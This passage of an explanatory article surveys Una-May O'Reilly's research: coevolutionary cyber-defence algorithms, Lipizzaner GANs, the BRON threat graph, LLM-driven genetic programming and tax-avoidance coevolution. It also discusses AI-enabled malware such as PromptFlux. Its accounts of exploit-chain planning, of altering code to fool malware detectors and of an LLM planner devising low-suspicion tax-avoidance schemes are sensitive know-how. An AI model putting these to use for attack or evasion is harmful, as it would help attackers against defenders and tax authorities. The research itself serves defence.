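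Coevolution can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of rocks gives way to paper, then scissors, then rock again, and every change is an improvement over the last opponent but nobody gets better overall. One population can also become so strong that every opponent loses equally badly, which leaves selection nothing to work with. The usual remedy is an archive of useful past candidates, so that old tests remain in force. Hemberg and colleagues compared five algorithms, three of them with archives:

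- Coev scores a candidate by its average result and has no archive.
- MinMax uses its worst result and has no archive.
- MaxSolve uses the average, with archives for both sides.
- IPCA drops a defender only if another one withstands all the same attacks and more.
- rIPCA applies the same rule to attackers too, which makes it faster but gives up IPCA's guarantee of steady progress.

Each algorithm ran 30 times for 20 generations. The populations had 40 members each, or 10 on the largest network. The best defenders' average final scores were:

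| Algorithm | 7 nodes | 25 nodes | 36 nodes | Running time, 7 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coev | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 10.6 s |
| MinMax | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 8.6 s |
| MaxSolve | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 11.3 s |
| IPCA | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 24.7 s |
| rIPCA | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 8.1 s |

IPCA did best on every network, with rIPCA second. But these scores are against opponents from the same run, so a defender may look good because its attackers were weak. O'Reilly and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, coevolution produces no clear champion. They address this with ESTABLO, a tool that pools attackers and defenders from many runs, tests every attacker against every defender, and ranks them by several criteria, leaving the final choice to a human designer.

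The scoring formulas also matter. The penalty for attacks in this problem is so small that an attacker who disabled all seven nodes of the smallest network would score 0.999 out of 1. An attacker with a limited budget would need a different formula. O'Reilly and Hemberg accept that measures of impact can vary, and say that a defender might prefer to plan for the worst case, the average case or a compromise. ESTABLO's multiple rankings help with that choice, but the modeller still defines the engagement results they use.

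In a second problem, message routing, much can depend on the simulator. The defender chooses between sending a message by the shortest path, flooding the network with copies, and using Chord's own routing. A successful defender scores 1 divided by the product of the time taken and the number of hops between nodes. Delivering a message in three time units over three hops therefore scores 1/9, while using twelve hops in the same time scores 1/36.

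When the simulator counted only hops around Chord's ring, the algorithms selected Chord. Hemberg and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by also counting hops through the underlying physical network. On the two smaller networks, the algorithms now sometimes selected Chord and sometimes flooding, and on the largest they always selected flooding. The researchers explained that the added detail had increased Chord's hop count.

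The archives also took more computing time here. On the largest network in the simpler simulation, IPCA took about 1,729 seconds and Coev took 180 to reach the same defender score.

O'Reilly and colleagues defend simulation because real test networks are slow to experiment on and full of irrelevant detail. They add that the grammars set out the model's assumptions in a form that security experts can check. The decoy study also used an existing network emulator and a real scanning tool. O'Reilly later helped develop DefendIt, a simple security game for studying how coevolution behaves, in *Analysis of a Pairwise Dominance Coevolutionary Algorithm And DefendIt* (Lehre, Hevia Fajardo and colleagues, 2023).

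### Lipizzaner

The group also applied coevolution to a contest within machine learning. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks: a generator that produces fake data, such as images, and a discriminator that tries to tell it from real data. Training often goes wrong, for example through "mode collapse", in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. In *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018) pointed out that coevolution researchers had studied the same failures decades earlier. The paper matched mode collapse to "focusing", in which a candidate learns to beat some opponents and neglects the rest.

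Their system, Lipizzaner, places generators and discriminators on a grid, usually one of each per cell. Each network competes with opponents in its own cell and the four adjacent ones, and good networks spread from neighbour to neighbour. Lipizzaner adjusts the networks through ordinary GAN training instead of random mutation, which it uses to tune settings such as the learning rate. The final product is a weighted mixture of neighbouring generators.

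In *Lipizzaner*, Schmiedlechner, Ng and colleagues (2018) tested the system on images of handwritten digits, using a score that is lower for images closer to real ones. They trained a single pair 2,880 times to match the computation used for a 12 × 12 grid. The best of those runs scored 22.5, still worse than the worst result from an 8 × 8 grid, 21.5. On photographs of celebrities, even a 2 × 2 grid could recover from collapse, but image quality did not improve significantly, with average scores of 31.9 for one pair, 30.3 for a 2 × 2 grid and 30.6 for a 4 × 4 grid. Larger grids required too much computation to test on the photographs, so the evidence that scale improves quality comes from the digits.

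A successor, Mustangs, added more variety by choosing at random among three training objectives in each round. Toutouh (2019) reported in *Spatial Evolutionary Generative Adversarial Networks* that Mustangs trained faster and produced more accurate networks on both sets of images.

### Public threat data and models of code

Real attackers use expert knowledge that RIVALS' simple grammars lack. Much of this knowledge is public, but it is spread across separate databases maintained by MITRE and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Hemberg, Kelly and colleagues combined these databases in a graph called BRON, described in *Linking Threat Tactics, Techniques, and Patterns with Defensive Weaknesses* (2020). Its nodes are the databases' entries: 12 attacker tactics, 266 techniques, 519 attack patterns, 314 types of weakness, about 145,000 specific vulnerabilities and about 220,000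 affected product configurations. Its edges are the cross-references already in the databases, which BRON makes searchable in both directions. A defender can start from an old version of a web browser and see how an attacker might use it, or start from an attacker's aim and find the products at risk.

The graph also exposed gaps in the data. Hemberg and colleagues looked up the ten vulnerabilities that the US government listed as the most exploited from 2016 to 2019. They could trace only four to any tactic. All four led to the same weakness, the same 50 attack patterns and the same three tactics, so the links did little to distinguish them. Across the whole graph, 74% of techniques had no link to an attack pattern. The team could not tell whether a missing link meant that no such attack existed or that nobody had recorded it, so a defender cannot treat a missing path as evidence of safety.

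The group then used such data in its simulated arms races. In *Coevolutionary Modeling of Cyber Attack Patterns and Mitigations Using Public Datasets* (2021), Shlapentokh-Rothman, Kelly and colleagues set known attack patterns against mitigations in a competition they called "stylized". The group later used BRON as a source of knowledge for its work with language models.

O'Reilly and her doctoral student Shashank Srikant set evolutionary algorithms aside to study how an adversary could exploit flaws in code, or fool a machine-learning model that analyses it. She told Busekroos, who profiled her for CSAIL, that malware-detecting neural networks "can be attacked just the same way" as those that process images. An attacker could alter a program so that it still works but the model misjudges it. The group studied changes to both source code and the binary form that computers run, and worked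 on detecting when someone had modified source code. O'Reilly said that finding bugs or malicious changes automatically requires a deep understanding of code, and that "we're not there yet".

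## How does her group use language models, and what does she say about AI-enabled attacks?

O'Reilly spent her doctorate trying to evolve code. Large language models (LLMs) can now write code on request, and her group has been combining the two methods. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes the starting point for this work, an algorithm called LLM_GP that keeps the cycle of genetic programming but uses a language model for many of the steps.

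### A prompt in place of a subtree swap

In LLM_GP, a candidate program is a piece of text instead of a tree. To mutate a candidate, the algorithm sends the language model a prompt built from a template. The prompt contains a couple of sample expressions, an instruction to "rephrase" the candidate as a new expression, a list of permitted symbols and the required answer format. If the reply is malformed, the algorithm keeps the candidate unchanged.

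For crossover, the group prompts the model with two parents and asks it to recombine their terms. A classical subtree swap always produces valid programs and keeps every part of the parents in one child or the other. The model, however, may drop or invent parts, and the group's software does not check for this.

The formal version of LLM_GP also lets the model create the first population, choose which programs become parents and which survive, score programs and run them. Hemberg and colleagues recommend running the code with an ordinary interpreter instead, because the models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic.

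In the paper's worked example, the model mutates (x₀ × x₁) + (1 − 0) into (x₀ × x₁) + 1, which simplifies the program without changing its output. Classical mutation ignores meaning, but a model prompted to rephrase an expression may well preserve it. Such mutations help keep programs short, but a search also needs ones that alter behaviour.

The team demonstrated LLM_GP on a very easy target, x₀² + x₁², with ten candidates, 30 generations and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran each method 30 times:

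| Method | Average time | Listed model fees |
|---|---|---|
| LLM_GP, model does everything except scoring | 1,664 s | $3.90 |
| LLM_GP, model does only initialisation, crossover and mutation | 743 s | $1.87 |
| Model asked directly for random solutions | 837 s | $2.63 |
| Ordinary GP | 0.10 s | $0 |
| Random programs, no model | 0.18 s | $0 |

The two LLM_GP versions took roughly 7,000 and 17,000 times as long as ordinary GP. Hemberg and colleagues analysed time, cost, program size and errors, but did not report which method found the target most often, so the demonstration does not show whether LLM_GP searches better than ordinary GP.

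Selection produced the most errors, probably because its prompt has to list so many candidates. When selection fails, the software picks parents at random, so fitter programs have no advantage in that step.

Language models have become much cheaper and more reliable since then, but the scientific concerns raised in the paper still apply. A problem and its solution may have been in a model's training data, which researchers often cannot inspect. Results can depend on the wording of a prompt, and a prompt that works with one model may not work with another. If researchers use a model through a company's online service, others may be unable to repeat the experiment.

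Hemberg and colleagues also ask how much human knowledge is hidden in the prompt, much as O'Reilly asked about primitives and tests in her thesis. They recommend that researchers check for leaked solutions, report the exact model and its costs, and keep separate leaderboards for GP and LLM-based methods, because GP has no equivalent to the cost of pre-training a model.

They still thought the approach was worth pursuing, because language models are trained on a vast amount of human-written code. They cited SEIDR, another team's system, which solved 19 of 25 problems in a standard benchmark with fewer than 1,000 program runs. But they pointed out that its developers had compared it only with a simple form of GP and had not counted the resources used in pre-training.

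### Tax schemes in plain English

O'Reilly was listed as the presenter of a new version of the tax study at EuroGP in Toulouse in April 2026. Langdon names Joy Bhattacharya and Erik Hemberg as her co-authors. Tax schemes again compete with audit policies, but both are now written in ordinary English.

According to the abstract in EvoStar's *Program for Thursday, April 9th* (2026), the system's evolutionary algorithm handles selection, replacement and fitness. The language model mutates the schemes and audit patterns by rewriting them, and judges whether a pattern matches a transaction. Conventional code therefore still handles selection, which caused the most errors in the LLM_GP demonstration.

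The 2016 study encoded tax rules by hand. Bhattacharya, Hemberg and O'Reilly argue that a language model makes this unnecessary, and that evolutionary search makes up for the model's "shallow knowledge" of tax. When they tested the system on iBOB, the scheme from the 2016 study, it generated variants of the scheme.

Bhattacharya (2025) reported stronger results in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, a master's-level project in the same line of work that O'Reilly and Hemberg supervised. One LLM agent, the planner, devised transactions to reduce both tax and suspicion, and another, the auditor, wrote patterns to catch them. The planner consistently found iBOB transactions, along with variants that Bhattacharya considered more effective than the known ones. The auditor's patterns became more targeted, and the two sides oscillated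 between avoidance and enforcement.

Rediscovering iBOB is weaker evidence here than it was in 2016. The earlier system worked only from its grammar, but the group's papers on iBOB have been public for about ten years, so the scheme may well be in a language model's training data. The new variants are better evidence if they work. A tax expert would need to check them, because a scheme written in English can sound right and still break a rule that the old simulator would have enforced.

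Using one known scheme is also a narrow test. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave language models three broader tasks: verifying tax strategies, filling gaps in incomplete ones and writing complete ones from scratch. They note that US tax law involves hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and other material.

### Opponents and game levels on request

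In *Policy Search through Genetic Programming and LLM-assisted Curriculum Learning*, Jorgensen, Nadizar and colleagues, including O'Reilly and Hemberg, asked whether a language model could write the tests that guide GP. Curriculum learning means presenting tests in order of increasing difficulty. GP evolved the game-playing programs, using mutation without crossover. The article appeared online in October 2025 and in a journal issue in June 2026.

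The first game was Connect-4, in which players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The team asked GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 to program easy, medium and difficult opponents, and also asked the larger Llama to program an expert-level one.

The models differed in how well they controlled difficulty. GPT-4's opponents beat a random player more often as the requested difficulty rose. The smaller Llama's opponents hardly differed across difficulty levels, and evolved players immediately beat its "difficult" one. The larger Llama's opponents were strong even when the team asked for an easy one, so beginners had no easy opponent to practise against.

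A short warm-up often helped. The best schedules spent 10% of the generations on each easier opponent they included and the rest on the difficult one, while longer warm-ups wasted time. Against the larger Llama's expert, however, one of the two program formats did better with no warm-up. The team also tested the players against minimax, a standard look-ahead strategy which had not been used in training. The best player trained with a warm-up and the player trained without one each won three games out of ten.

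For the second game, Super Mario Bros, the team generated levels with MarioGPT, a model specialised for that task. The levels do not always match the prompt, and 12% are impossible to finish, so the team first had an existing game-playing program try each one.

Programs that trained on three levels at once did better than those that trained on one at a time, probably because training on a single level favors programs that specialize in it temporarily. On 15 levels from the original game, the two curricula with three levels at once ranked highest overall. But on new difficult levels, neither curriculum was significantly better than training on three difficult levels from the start. Each run took about a day on a 48-core machine, so the team did only ten per setting and could have missed a small advantage.

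Language models can evidently supply usable tests, but someone still has to check how hard the tests are and decide how to schedule them. In this study, the models wrote the tests without feedback on how the evolving programs were performing. Two of the co-authors changed that in a follow-up without O'Reilly. In *Interactive LLM-assisted Curriculum Learning for Multi-Task Evolutionary Policy Search*, Sakallioglu, Nadizar and Medvet (2026) trained a simulated robot to navigate around obstacles, and gave the model the results of each stage before it designed the next arena. This worked better than a curriculum fixed in advance. When the model was also given plots of the robot's progress and path, the results were competitive with those from curricula designed by human experts.

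### Asking BRON questions

The group has also connected a language model to BRON, its graph of public data on threats and vulnerabilities. O'Reilly described this in Mokslo Lietuva's *Dr. Una-May O'Reilly from MIT*, an undated interview before a conference in Lithuania. Researchers can ask a question in English, and the model writes the database query and helps interpret the answer.

A related project adds classical planning, an older branch of AI. A planning program starts with a situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, each with conditions that must be met first. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. O'Reilly told Woods that her group uses BRON, generative AI and planning together to show how an attacker might chain exploits through a network.

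Defenders can use these chains to decide what to fix first. If several possible chains pass through the same unpatched server, fixing it breaks all of them, so it may deserve priority over a more serious flaw on a machine that attackers can't use to reach others. The same information can help red teams, the specialists who play the attacker in security tests. But it is only as complete as the data, and many links were missing when the group first published BRON. These gaps can be harder to notice when a language model gives a fluent answer.

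### What she tells defenders

In a January 2025 *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, O'Reilly argued for simulating attackers. Real attackers range from amateurs who try well-known exploits on everyone, through criminal groups, to state-supported teams that plan slow, barely visible campaigns and may plant evidence against someone else. She wants AI agents to reproduce these attackers' skill and decision-making so that defenders can practise against them before a real attack. Letting both sides adapt, as in RIVALS, can also show how attackers might respond to a new defence.

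She gave no figures for how often such agents find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses. *What is artificial adversarial intelligence?*, from the MIT Sloan business school, draws on the interview to define her term more narrowly than she does, as an approach to cyber defence.

In the July 2025 interview with Woods, she advised companies to think adversarially. A bank can spend heavily on better locks and bulletproof glass and still lose money to someone who steals the password for electronic transfers. She also urged companies to share information about breaches, privately and safely, at the moment when doing so feels wrong. Researchers like her need such data to model attackers' strategies, so she has a professional interest in the advice, but her models do need checking against real attacks.

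She called technology a "double-edged sword" that can serve defence as well as attack. In the Lithuanian interview, she said much of the new risk to individuals comes from fake images and videos, which make it easier to trick people into giving up a password.

### Agents inside the network

O'Reilly agreed, in her comments to Woods, that worry about AI agents in cybersecurity was legitimate. But she thought it "highly unlikely" that attacks would involve "intelligent autonomous AI agents being deployed in networks or devices" and consulting an LLM while there. "You would detect something running that was making calls to a language model," she said. She expected attackers to use generative AI beforehand instead, to "prepare their attacks with greater speed, accuracy, and volume".

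O'Reilly's prediction concerns software inside the victim's network, so malware that queries a model from the victim's machine is relevant to it. An attacker can also run an AI agent on their own computers and attack from outside. The victim cannot see that agent's calls to its model, so O'Reilly's argument about detection does not apply, and such an attack would not disprove her prediction.

Google described malware of this kind less than four months later, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November. Its analysts reported that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", including tools that change their behaviour while running. One example is PromptFlux, which uses Google's Gemini model to help disguise its own code, according to *Google Warns* (2025), a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT.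 TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) says Google named five such malware families and found evidence that a Russia-linked group had used one of them, Promptsteal, against Ukraine.

Her prediction therefore looks too confident. People have built software that consults a model from a victim's machine, despite the risk of detection. Detection may also be harder than she implied, because a call to Gemini does not stand out in a company whose staff use Gemini all day.

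But she was talking about intelligent autonomous agents. A program that uses a model to disguise its code is much simpler, because it doesn't have to choose targets or plan a campaign. Google's analysts also found this malware, which gives some support to her view that it is detectable but doesn't show that defenders would catch it in time.

Her other expectation, that AI would mainly help attackers prepare, has held up better. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes attackers using AI in the last quarter of 2025 to do reconnaissance, deceive people and develop malware faster. O'Reilly made much the same point in the Lithuanian interview, saying that AI makes attackers more productive and "perhaps a little bit more adaptive". She did not return to the question of agents inside a network in that interview.

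She also made her broadest comments on AI safety in that interview. She worries about language models making critical decisions at high speed without human oversight, and about people trusting them because they seem intelligent or friendly. She called them "stochastic parrots", meaning statistical predictors without deep understanding. That label poorly describes what current models can do. She wants all of society to help work out how to use AI responsibly. In these three interviews she proposes no specific regulation and does not discuss AI taking over.
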